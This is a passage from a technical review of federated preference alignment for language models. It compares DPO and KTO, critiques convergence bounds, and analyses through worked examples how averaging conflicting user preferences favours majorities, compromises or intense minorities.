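The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which equals the average of $r_\theta$ over the trained model's responses. Training pushes $r_\theta$ above this point for good responses and below it for bad ones. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for an imbalance between good and bad responses, for example when users press thumbs-up far more often than thumbs-down.

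KTO also gives less weight than DPO to examples that the model gets badly wrong. The logistic function is steepest in the middle, so a response has the most influence when $r_\theta$ is close to the reference point $z_0$. A good response far below that point, with $\beta(r_\theta - z_0) = -4$, has a weight of 0.018, compared with 0.25 at the reference point. A DPO pair with a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.98. KTO may therefore be less affected by mistaken labels, but the model could also learn little from a client whose ratings strongly contradict what it has learned from the others.

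In centralised training, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples.

### KTO against DPO in a federation

*Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Spadea and Seneviratne, 2025) compares the two methods on Alpaca-7B. The preference pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each simulated client held one user's data. For KTO, the researchers split each pair into a good example and a bad one.

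They also tested KTO after randomly reassigning the examples to clients, keeping the number per client the same. The good and bad answers to a prompt then usually belonged to different clients, so DPO could not run. They ran each experiment with FedAvg and the six variants from OpenFedLLM. The scores below for the trained models are averages over these seven algorithms.

| Training | MT-Bench, first question (out of 10) | Vicuna (out of 10) | AdvBench (%) |
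|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | 7.51 | 7.51 | 9.6 |
| DPO | 8.03 | 7.86 | 11.8 |
| KTO, original clients | 8.39 | 8.33 | 13.9 |
| KTO, redistributed | 8.25 | 8.31 | 14.7 |

With the original clients, KTO beat DPO in all 21 combinations of algorithm and test. With redistributed data, it did so in 20, losing only on MT-Bench with SCAFFOLD. The runs share a base model, a dataset and, on two of the tests, a judge (the language model JudgeLM-13B), so the 21 results are not independent. Spadea and Seneviratne report no repeated runs. Every model refused fewer than 18% of the harmful requests on AdvBench, so none was safe by this measure.

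Random reassignment makes clients more alike because it mixes the choices of different users, yet the researchers treat the redistributed setting as a test of resilience to heterogeneous data. The setting does show that a federation can learn from good and bad answers that no single client could pair up.

The labels can also differ from the ratings people would give. When someone prefers one of two good answers, KTO receives the other as a bad example, though that person might have given it a thumbs-up. A test with real ratings would avoid this problem. Spadea and Seneviratne call for a dataset designed for single responses, and for measurements of memory and communication, which their study does not include.

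### A convergence bound for FedDPO

The experiments cover a few settings and numbers of rounds. Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, instead tries to prove how fast FedDPO converges in general. The analysis makes these assumptions:

- The model is log-linear. Each possible action has a fixed list of features, and training learns only how to weight them.
- Each client's loss is smooth: its gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as the parameters.
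- Gradients computed on batches are correct on average, with a variance of at most $\zeta^2$.
- The clients' own gradients differ from the average gradient by at most $\kappa^2$ in mean square. This is the measure of data heterogeneity, and it is zero if all clients have the same loss.
- The correlation between steps in a response fades exponentially with their distance.

The log-linear form lets Jiang calculate the smoothness constant for DPO:

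$$L = (\beta^2 C + 2\beta)\, s^2 H,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a response, $s^2$ bounds the size of the gradient at each step, and $C$ accounts for correlation between steps. The bound on $\zeta^2$ is also proportional to $H$. Responses twice as long therefore halve the step size that the theorem allows.

Let $F$ be the average DPO loss over all clients, $\eta$ the step size, $E$ the number of local steps and $R$ the number of rounds. In each round, the server selects $S$ of the $N$ clients. For step sizes up to $\eta = S/(16LNE)$, the published theorem states that

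$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=0}^{R-1} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2 \le \frac{2(F(\theta^0) - F^*)}{\eta E R} + \frac{8L\eta\zeta^2}{S} + 16L^2\eta^2E\kappa^2 + \frac{16L^2\eta^2E^2\zeta^2}{S},$$

where $F^*$ is the lowest possible value of $F$. The left side is the average squared size of the gradient. A small value means that the training has come close to a stationary point, where no small change of the parameters lowers the average loss appreciably.

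| Term | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| $2(F(\theta^0) - F^*)/(\eta ER)$ | Distance from the lowest loss at the start | More rounds, more or larger steps |
| $8L\eta\zeta^2/S$ | Noise from training on batches | Smaller steps, more clients per round |
| $16L^2\eta^2E\kappa^2$ | Drift caused by differences between clients | Smaller steps, fewer local steps |
| $16L^2\eta^2E^2\zeta^2/S$ | Noise that builds up during local training | Smaller steps, fewer local steps, more clients per round |

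More local steps speed up training when $\eta$ is fixed, but the largest permitted step size is inversely proportional to the number of local steps, $E$. At that limit, $\eta E$ is constant, so adding local steps no longer shrinks the starting-distance term. Partial participation also lowers the limit. With 10 local steps, the limit is $1/(400L)$ when two of five clients take part in each round, while a separate version of the theorem permits $1/(80L)$ when all five do.

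The printed proof does not establish the drift term. The last inequality it derives has a constant, $2\kappa^2$, which does not shrink with the step size. Jiang then replaces this constant with terms that do shrink and calls the result a coarser bound, but the replacement is invalid for small steps. The proof for the decentralised method avoids such a constant by averaging the clients' gradients before bounding their differences, and the same approach could probably work here. The drift term would then probably grow with $E^2$, because the distance a client drifts is roughly proportional to its number of steps.

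The bound also leaves out the error caused by selecting only some of the clients. In an example from Jiang's proofs, half the clients have the lowest loss at $+\alpha$ and the other half at $-\alpha$. If one client trains per round, the model keeps moving back and forth around the midpoint, even without batch noise. A short calculation gives an average squared gradient of about $\eta E \kappa^2/2$ after many rounds, which exceeds the published bound when the steps are small. Selecting more clients or taking smaller steps reduces this movement. Until someone corrects the theorem, its terms are better read as a guide to what influences training than as a guarantee.

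Jiang's experiments used DistilGPT-2, with about 82 million parameters, and five clients with 120 pairs each. On Reddit answers from SHP, the gap to a stationary point after 80 rounds fell from about 0.87 with one local step per round to about 0.10 with three and 0.04 with six. The runs with more local steps also included more total training, so they do not show whether local training is better than frequent averaging for the same amount of work. The gap also fell with more clients per round, from about 0.56 with one to about 0.29 with three and 0.10 with five.

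A transformer is not log-linear, so the calculated constants don't carry over to real language models. The experiments also contain little evidence about disagreement between clients. Jiang describes the clients as heterogeneous because their pairs do not overlap, but two clients can hold different pairs and still want the same kind of answer.

### Training without a server

In decentralised DPO, the clients exchange models directly with their neighbours in a network. Client $i$ combines a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' parameters with a gradient step on its own pairs:

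$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\theta_j^t - \eta\, \nabla F_i(\theta_i^t).$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is zero when clients $i$ and $j$ are not connected. A number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 describes how slowly information spreads through the network. $\rho$ is 0 when every client averages equally with all the others. In Jiang's five-client networks, it is about 0.54 for a ring and 0.87 for a chain.

For $\eta \le \sqrt{1-\rho^2}/(4L)$, Jiang's theorem bounds the average squared gradient, measured at the mean of the clients' parameters $\bar\theta$, by

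$$\frac{2(F(\bar\theta^0) - F^*)}{\eta R} + \frac{32L^2\eta^2\zeta^2}{1-\rho^2} + \frac{16L^2\eta^2\kappa^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

$E$ does not appear because the analysis assumes one local step between exchanges. Noise and heterogeneity matter more when the network is poorly connected. For the same step size, the last two terms are about four times as large in the chain as in the fully connected network. The proof drops a factor of two where it bounds the disagreement between clients, so the exact constants are unreliable.

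In the SHP experiment, disagreement between the clients' parameters was about 0.35 in the chain, 0.04 in the ring and close to zero in the fully connected network. It was 0.40 in a star, where four clients connect only to a central one, although with a $\rho$ of 0.45 the star should have had less disagreement than the ring. Jiang attributes this exception to the uneven structure of such a small star.

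Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, warn of reference drift, in which clients come to use different reference models and so train towards different goals. They argue that a network without a server cannot keep these models synchronised. Drift is a problem only if the reference models change, because clients that start from the same model and keep it frozen already share a reference.

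Their illustration of the danger also fails to isolate the effect of different reference models. In it, two clients have opposite preferences and different reference models, and their updates cancel out. With equal weights and the same starting model, the opposite preferences would make the updates cancel out even under a shared reference model.

As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues propose resetting the reference model periodically. In a federation, the server sends out the current global model as the new reference. Without a server, each client uses the average of its neighbourhood's models. They tested this with five clients, 120 preference pairs and a GPT-2 model with 16 million parameters and no pretraining. After 50 rounds, centralised DPO reached a loss of about 0.42 and FedDPO with resets about 0.62. FedDPO without resets and the server-free version with resets both stayed between 0.68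 and 0.70, close to the initial loss of 0.69.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the first failure to reference drift and the second to resetting the references too often. But if every client in the run without resets kept the initial model as its reference, reference drift could not have caused the failure. Results from such a small, untrained model are in any case a weak reason to abandon a fixed reference, especially since repeated resets weaken the tie to the original model.

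### How large an adapter DPO needs

Jiang and colleagues also ask whether low-rank adapters can express what DPO has to learn. Training must make one response more likely and another less likely, and they suggest that this may require independent changes that a single small adapter cannot represent. They regard the rank DPO requires as an open theoretical problem.

Learning to prefer one response over another does not by itself require a high-rank adapter. At the point where two responses first differ, the preceding text is the same, and a rank-1 change to the model's output layer can raise the score of one token and lower that of the other. A higher rank is more likely to be needed when many prompts each require a different change. In a federation, one shared adapter has to hold the changes that all the clients need. Ye and colleagues used rank 8 for their preference experiments but did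 not compare it with other ranks, so their results don't show what rank is needed.

### What a stationary point leaves open

Even a correct proof of convergence would concern only the average loss. In the earlier example, 70% always prefer the short answer and 30% always prefer the long one. If these are clients with equally many pairs each, the average DPO loss is lowest when the model's margin gives the short answer a 70% chance of being preferred. The gradient is zero at that point because each of the larger group's pairs has a weight of 0.3 and each of the smaller group's has a weight of 0.7, so the two groups' contributions cancel.

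The larger group's loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.36, but the smaller group's has risen from 0.69 to 1.20, so the model fits the smaller group's preferences worse than before training. The average loss has still fallen from 0.69 to 0.61, and a federation that monitored only the average would not notice that the fit had worsened for one group.

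## What averaging does to conflicting preferences

When clients disagree, an averaged model may match the larger group's preferences almost completely, stay as it was before training, or settle on a response that neither group likes best. An example with a single prompt shows what determines the outcome and also tests the main theoretical results.

### Two groups and two responses

Group A has 60% of the weight in the average and prefers response 1 in 90% of comparisons. Group B has the other 40% and prefers response 2, also in 90% of comparisons. Fitted separately, A's data give a reward gap of $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in favour of response 1, and B's data give a gap of −2.20. Fitted together, they give

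$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58, \qquad \log\frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 0.32.$$

The fitted reward describes somebody who slightly prefers response 1. Nobody in either group is like that.

The tuned model does not inherit this near-indifference. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, the best policy under DPO satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \left(\frac{0.58}{0.42}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

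With $\beta = 1$, the model would give response 1 in 58% of its answers, the same as the pooled rate. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises the odds to the tenth power, which increases the share to 96%, so Group B, with 40% of the weight, gets its preferred response 4% of the time.

Suppose the model has one parameter, the log-odds of response 1 against response 2. At the start of training, A's data push it up with a gradient of magnitude $0.4\beta$, and B's data push it down with a gradient of the same magnitude. Weighting reduces these to $0.24\beta$ and $0.16\beta$, which mostly cancel, leaving a net upward gradient of $0.08\beta$. The parameter rises until the weighted gradients balance, at the pooled gap of 0.32.

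With equal weights, the two groups' updates cancel from the first step. The pooled rate is 50%, the gap is zero and the model stays at its reference. This treats the groups equally only if the reference does. If the reference model gave response 1 in 90% of its answers, it would continue to do so, and the participation of B's members in training would have no effect on the answer.

Jiang and colleagues write that FedAvg "satisfies no client well" when local gradients oppose each other. This is true when the groups are the same size and the reference model favors neither group's preferences. With a 60/40 split and a small $\beta$, FedAvg satisfies the majority, group A, very well.

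### Local steps as a voting rule

So far, the calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum of the pooled loss. FedAvg does so in this example if each client takes one small step per round. Now let each client train to its own optimum before the server averages. A's clients return a gap of 2.20 and B's return −2.20, so the result is

$$0.6 \times 2.20 - 0.4 \times 2.20 = 0.44.$$

The model then gives response 1 about 99% of the time instead of 96%. Only the amount of local training has changed, while the data, the weights and the loss are the same as before.

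The difference is small here because both groups are equally decisive. In general, frequent averaging combines the groups' choice rates, and long local training combines their log-odds:

$$h_{\text{frequent}} = \log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}, \quad \bar p = \sum_k w_k p_k, \qquad\qquad h_{\text{local}} = \sum_k w_k \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k},$$

where $w_k$ is a group's weight and $p_k$ is how often it prefers response 1. Log-odds grow rapidly as a rate approaches 0 or 1, so long local training gives more influence to groups whose choices are nearly unanimous.

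This can reverse the outcome. Suppose A prefers response 1 in 85% of comparisons and B prefers response 2 in 98%. The pooled rate for response 1 is 51.8%, and the model gives response 1 in 67% of its answers. If the clients instead train to their own optima before averaging, the gap is −0.52 and the share of response 1 falls below 1%. Which group's preference the model follows therefore depends on the number of local steps, which is usually chosen to reduce communication.

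One could defend either result. The second gives weight to strength of preference, if near-unanimous choices indicate strong feeling, but it also rewards exaggeration. If B's members chose response 2 in 99.9% of comparisons instead of 98%, the pooled rate would drop by less than one percentage point, but the magnitude of B's log-odds would grow from 3.9 to 6.9.

In a real language model, unlike a one-parameter model, averaging adapters does not exactly average log-odds. In most experiments, clients also stop training long before they reach their own optimum. The 10 local steps that Ye and colleagues used for FedDPO probably keep training close to the pooled result. How the number of local steps affects the gap between federated and centralised DPO is still an open question in the research agenda of Jiang and colleagues.

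### When a compromise wins

People often disagree about two extremes but would accept something in between, such as a short answer with one paragraph of detail. Let response 3 be such a compromise, to which both groups give a reward of $c$, on a scale where each group gives its own favourite 2.20 and the other group's favourite 0. Suppose the data contain equally many comparisons of each of the three pairs, and the reference model gives the three responses equally often.

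| Situation | Response 1 | Response 2 | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 split, two responses | 96% | 4% | – |
| 50/50 split, two responses | 50% | 50% | – |
| 60/40 split, compromise halfway ($c = 1.10$) | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 60/40 split, compromise close to both favourites ($c = 1.79$) | 3% | 0.1% | 97% |

The halfway compromise loses because each group prefers its favourite to it 75% of the time and A has the larger weight. With $c = 1.79$, each group prefers its favourite only 60% of the time, and the compromise wins easily. The compromise starts to win at $c \approx 1.33$, where each group prefers its favourite about 70% of the time. If the groups were equal, any compromise better than halfway would win.

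The compromise also has to appear among the model's answers. If the reference model wrote the compromise only 1% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other responses, the tuned model in the last row would write it 41% of the time, less often than response 1, at 57%. If the clients' pairs contain only the two extremes, they provide no direct evidence that a better answer for both groups exists.

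In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects that averaging partially satisfies everyone and that it suppresses minorities, which are different outcomes. In her example, 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want caveats, and she expects the model to become direct. This matches the first row of the table. Averaging would partly satisfy both groups only if there were an acceptable middle answer or the groups had nearly equal weights.

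### Pooling effects and federated effects

A developer who collected all the pairs in one place would get every result in the table. The fictitious average person, the amplified majority and the cancelled gradients come from fitting one reward or one policy to mixed data, which centralised training does too. In both federated and centralised training, a group whose members supply more pairs usually has more influence.

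The effect of local steps comes from federated training, as does the effect of choosing clients at random for each round. If the server draws five equally weighted clients from a large population with a 60/40 split, B's clients are in the majority in about 32% of rounds, and those rounds push a model that is still near its starting point towards response 2. This evens out over many rounds with small steps, but the final model may depend on which clients took part last.

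Jiang and colleagues expect a federation to be better calibrated than centralised alignment because it can reach hospitals and communities outside the usual pool of annotators. Broader participation changes the weights in the average, but not how a single model treats a small group with opposed preferences. If a newcomer with 5% of the weight disagreed with everyone else, the pooled rate in this example would be 86%, and the model would still give the majority's response almost every time.

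A federation has one advantage over an anonymous pool in that it keeps track of which comparisons came from the same client. FedAvg uses that information only for weighting, whereas FedBiscuit also uses it to group clients.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. They first show that the pooled reward model fits the weighted average of the groups' preferences, 0.58 in the example. They then bound how far its parameters $\phi^*$ are from those that suit group $u$:

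$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's weight and $D$ limits the size of the reward model's features. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice rates, which is 0.8 in the example. For B, $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, and for A it is 0.32, which are exactly the distances between the pooled rate and each group's own rate. The bound is loose. If a single feature is ½ for response 1 and −½ for response 2, the bound for B is 0.24 and the true distance is 2.52.

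A second theorem extends this to the language model. The alignment gap is how much lower the shared model scores than a model tuned for one group alone, measured by that group's own reward with the KL penalty included. The theorem states that this gap is at least proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)/\beta^2$, so it grows for small and distinctive groups. However, the proof sketch bounds the gap by the squared distance between rewards, which would give the square of $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$. The published bound omits the square, so it seems too strong when groups differ only a little.

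Calling this an impossibility of single-reward RLHF is also somewhat misleading, because no model that gives everyone the same answers can be the best one for two groups with opposed preferences, however many reward models the developer trains. The theorem shows that at least one group must get a model that isn't the best for it, but not that this group must be the minority.

The remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose changes which groups lose out. It sorts people into groups and trains a reward model for each, much as FedBiscuit does with its selectors. At each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to increase that group's reward.

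In the two-response example, this rule leads to an even split of answers whatever the groups' sizes. With a compromise available, it favours the compromise once $c$ is above half the full reward, whereas the pooled fit needs about 60%. However, preference pairs determine a group's rewards only up to an added constant. If A's reward model scored every response 3 points higher, B would always look worse off and training would optimise the policy for B alone. The rule therefore needs a common zero point, such as each group's reward for the reference model's answers. Some federated systems use similar minimum or adaptive rules.

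Their experiments show how a pooled reward model fails as one group of users shrinks. They simulated the users by prompting GPT-4 with different preferences. The last column shows overall accuracy recalculated with each group weighted by its size.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain mean of the two | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
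| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

Accuracy for the minority drops below chance at 2:1 and keeps falling. The weighted average ends slightly higher than it began, so a developer who tested on a representative sample of users would not notice the failure.

The researchers then tuned Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untuned model. With a pooled reward at 10:1, the tuned model won 45% to 46% of comparisons by the minority's standard on three datasets, so tuning probably made it slightly worse for that group. MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60%. But its reward models appear to have learned from evenly split groups, so the fairer comparison is with the pooled model at 1:1, which won 52% to 54% for the same groups. The test had only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences may be noise.

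In an experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. A review can easily be both, so the experiment shows that a pooled reward can fail to satisfy both groups even when their preferences are compatible. It provides little evidence about groups that want incompatible things.

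### Labellers who agree about everything except the verdict

People can prefer different responses even when they agree about each response's qualities. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes labellers who agree that one response is more helpful and the other less harmful, but who weigh these qualities differently. When asked only which response is better, they give conflicting labels that don't record what they agree on.

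Zhong and colleagues argue that optimising a single objective on such labels can lead to a dominated solution, one where another model is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. This is a stronger criticism than saying it favours the majority, because a single objective can fit every labeller badly. In the worked example, this happens when the two groups are equal in size and their pairs never include the compromise. The model stays at an even mix of the two extremes, which gives each group an average reward of 1.10. With $c = 1.79$, a model that always gave the compromise would be better for both groups.

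The argument depends on which responses the labellers compared. If every group gives response $a$ a higher reward than response $b$, then $a$ wins more often than $b$ against any other response, and the pooled fit ranks $a$ above $b$ as long as the data cover all pairs equally. A pooled fit that ranks $b$ above $a$ therefore points to missing or uneven comparisons, or to imperfect training. A federation could reduce this problem by having clients compare more varied responses.

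Panacea collects separate labels for each dimension and trains one model that takes the user's weighting of those dimensions as an input, which is a form of personalisation. Clients who have recorded only which response they preferred would have to label their data again.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

With more than two responses, it is less obvious which one a pooled fit will favour. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it ranks them by their Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate's score depends on how many others it beats. For response $a$ in a set $\mathcal{A}$, the count is

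$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

the average chance that a random person prefers $a$ to a random response from the set. The result assumes that the data cover all pairs equally and that the reward model can fit any set of scores. It accounts for the compromise in the worked example. With $c = 1.79$, the compromise wins 58% of comparisons with response 1 and 67% with response 2. Response 1 wins 58% against response 2 but only 42% against the compromise.

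The Borda count scores an answer by how many other responses it beats, with less weight on how much the answer matters to anyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If including the information makes the answer 1 point less useful to each high-income student and 20 points more useful to each low-income student, it raises average usefulness even when only 20% of students have low incomes, but the other 80% still vote against it.

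A synthetic test by the same researchers shows an even larger discrepancy. Each alternative is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Everyone assigns a utility of $a$ to alternatives below 0.8. For alternatives at 0.8 or above, half the population assigns $2a$ and the other half assigns 0, so the average utility is still $a$. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an alternative with an average utility of 0.9 equal to one at 0.4, because half the population puts the first at the bottom.

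Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat this as simply a defect, since a rule that always followed the most intense preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the pooled ranking agrees with average utility when hidden differences between people affect all responses in the same random way. This condition fails when organised groups disagree with each other.

They also tested conflicting criteria using the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into answering dangerous requests. A model trained on the harmlessness labels did so for only 4%, but its accuracy at judging helpfulness was no better than chance. The pooled model fell between them on jailbreak prompts, at 25%, and its helpfulness accuracy was 68%, compared with 73% for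 the model trained on helpfulness alone. Neither criterion dominated the pooled model, partly because helpfulness mattered mainly for ordinary questions and harmlessness for jailbreak prompts.

The proposed method has the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the response. On the combined data, one version attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden differences, compared with 11% and 23% on the separate sets. The method could help a federation whose server does not know which groups its clients belong to, although it identifies contested responses without showing who holds which view.

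### Majority cycles

Sometimes no set of rewards can reproduce what majorities prefer. Take three groups of equal size that always choose by these rankings:

- Group A: 1, then 2, then 3.
- Group B: 2, then 3, then 1.
- Group C: 3, then 1, then 2.

Two thirds of people prefer response 1 to response 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No rewards can match this Condorcet cycle, because they would have to satisfy $r_1 > r_2 > r_3 > r_1$. The pooled fit gives all three responses the same reward, so the model stays at its reference, as it does with two equal groups.

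According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. The paper also shows that if at least three people rank the responses at random, under a model that allows some rankings to be much more likely than others, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

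It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The theorem concerns whether a cycle exists anywhere among the responses, and a language model can produce an enormous number of responses. A cycle among three poor answers would not affect which answer comes first. Real people also tend to agree that some responses are bad, and random rankings only partly capture this agreement.

Liu and colleagues recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which directly uses the rates at which people prefer one response to another. It looks for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time to those of any other policy. Without a KL penalty, this policy mixes several responses only if no single response beats all the others by majority. In the three-group cycle, it gives each response a third of the time. In the 60/40 example, response 1 wins 58% of comparisons, so the policy always gives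 response 1. Nash learning preserves variety when majorities are inconsistent, but it doesn't protect a minority from a consistent majority.

### Arrow's theorem and strength of preference

Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. As Gârbacea summarises it, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Transitivity: if the collective ranking puts 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, it also puts 1 above 3.
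- Pareto efficiency: an option that everybody prefers to another ranks above it.
- Non-dictatorship: no one person's ranking always decides.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

A fitted reward is always transitive, and with balanced comparisons it respects unanimous preferences, but it does not satisfy independence. In the 60/40 example, suppose we add a response 4 that A strongly dislikes and B finds tolerable. A prefers each of the original responses to response 4 at least 98% of the time. B prefers response 2 to response 4 in 75% of comparisons, and response 4 to response 1 in 75%. Overall, response 1 then beats response 4 in 70% of comparisons, and response 2 beats it in 89%. Response 2 now has a higher Borda count than response 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, response 2's share of the model's answers rises from 4% to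 about 61%, although A's and B's preferences between responses 1 and 2 have not changed and the model almost never gives response 4. A federation's result can therefore depend on which weak answers its clients compared.

Gârbacea uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no way of combining preferences is neutral, but acknowledges that the theorem's conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF. One reason is that the theorem covers only rules whose inputs are each person's ranking of the options. It does not rule out averaging how much each response is worth to each person on a common scale. If those values were known, averaging them would give a transitive ranking without a dictator, and the order of two responses would depend only on their own values.

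Preference pairs don't directly record how strongly people prefer one response to another. If people always choose their favourite, mild and intense preferences produce the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. When choices are noisy, their frequency gives some indication of strength. Somebody who picks response 1 in 60% of comparisons probably cares less than somebody who picks it in 95%. But consistency is an imperfect measure of strength, since a person may choose consistently even when they care little about the difference.

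### How much average satisfaction is lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much this missing information can reduce average utility. They assume that every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve by the average utility that the method achieves. The method's distortion is this ratio in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half of the possible average utility.

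Let $\kappa$ describe how sharply choices depend on utility. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible responses. For $\kappa = 5$, this is about 2.5.

The proof uses a population in which a small minority greatly values one special response and nothing else, while the majority slightly prefers every other response to it. Because the logistic function flattens out, the minority's preference shifts the choice rate by less than its size would suggest. With the right group sizes, every comparison therefore comes out at 50%. The special response has 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from these comparisons.

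Nash learning achieves this lower bound. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. Without a KL constraint, their distortion is at most the square of the bound, or 6.4 for $\kappa = 5$. With a constraint, it can grow exponentially in $\kappa$, as an example with three responses shows. One response is popular and appears in nearly all comparisons, but the reference model almost never generates it. The reward model fits the comparisons with the popular response and ranks the other two in the wrong order. The KL constraint then restricts the policy's choice to those two.

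A federation that runs DPO on old preference pairs could have a mild form of this problem, since clients may have compared responses unlike those the model generates. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how large the distortion can get when the compared responses come from the reference model, and only the weaker lower bound for unconstrained RLHF is known in that case.

Distortion also measures only average utility. In the 60/40 example, response 1 has the highest average utility, so a model that always gives it has no distortion, even though 40% of the population rejects that response.

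A federation may be able to recover part of the lost information. Gölz and colleagues point out that many comparisons from one person would reveal that person's utilities, up to a constant, and that the difficulty comes from mixing unlabelled users. In a federation, each client's data stay separate until the server averages. In the one-parameter model, training each client to its own optimum before averaging amounts to estimating each client's utilities and then averaging them. This is how response 2 could win in the 85/98 example despite losing the pooled vote. The method works only if each client has enough comparisons and they reflect one set of preferences. If a hospital's doctors disagree, for example, its own data already mix different preferences.

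## Reinforcement learning with rewards scored by clients or groups

DPO trains a model on answers that people compared before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers as it trains, and each answer needs a score. A federation can do this in two ways. In the first, every client trains its own copy of the language model on its own reward, and the server averages the copies. In the second, the server keeps the only copy, sends the model's answers out for scoring, and combines the scores before it updates the model.

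When clients disagree, a server that collects their scores can tell which clients like the model's answers, which it cannot learn from averaged parameters. It can then give more weight to the clients it serves badly.

### FedRLHF

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, have every client run reinforcement learning locally. Client $k$ uses the reward

$$R_k(s,a) = R_k^0(s,a) + \lambda H_k(s,a).$$

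For a language model, the state $s$ is the text so far and the action $a$ is the next token. The intrinsic reward $R_k^0$ measures something like fluency, $H_k$ is the client's human feedback, and $\lambda$ sets how much the feedback counts.

The rounds follow FedAvg with equal weights. In each round, a client generates outputs, scores them and takes $\tau$ gradient steps. The aim is to maximise $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k J_k(\theta)$, where $J_k$ is client $k$'s expected total reward, discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step.

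After local training, each client's policy fits that client's feedback, but the next round starts from the averaged policy. Fan and colleagues suggest that clients could keep some parameters private, but the algorithm they analyse does not include this.

### A bound with two permanent errors

Fan and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, with step size $1/(L\tau)$, the averaged parameters satisfy

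$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta^*) - J(\theta_{\text{avg}})\big] \le \frac{L}{\mu T}\big(J(\theta^*) - J(\theta_0)\big) + \frac{G^2 + \sigma^2}{2\mu K} + \frac{L}{\mu}\lambda H_{\max}.$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the gradients change, $G$ limits their size, $\sigma^2$ is their variance and $H_{\max}$ is the strongest possible feedback. The constant $\mu$ comes from the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a large gradient wherever performance is far from the best. The condition rules out poor policies where training could get stuck, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning.

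Only the first term shrinks with more rounds. The last term is odd because $J$ already includes the feedback, so a policy that maximises $J$ should have learned from it. Feedback can change a policy's return by at most $2\lambda H_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error the theorem allows exceeds this maximum once $L/\mu$ is above 20, so the theorem can't show that the policy has learned anything from the feedback.

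A more serious problem is that the middle term falls towards zero as the number of clients grows, although client drift, unlike random noise, doesn't average out. In the earlier example with losses $w^2$ and $9(w-10)^2$, ten local steps of the size in the theorem lead to $w \approx 8.6$ instead of 9, however many clients of each kind take part. The bound is therefore too low when clients have different rewards and take more than one local step.

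### Shared performance and personalisation

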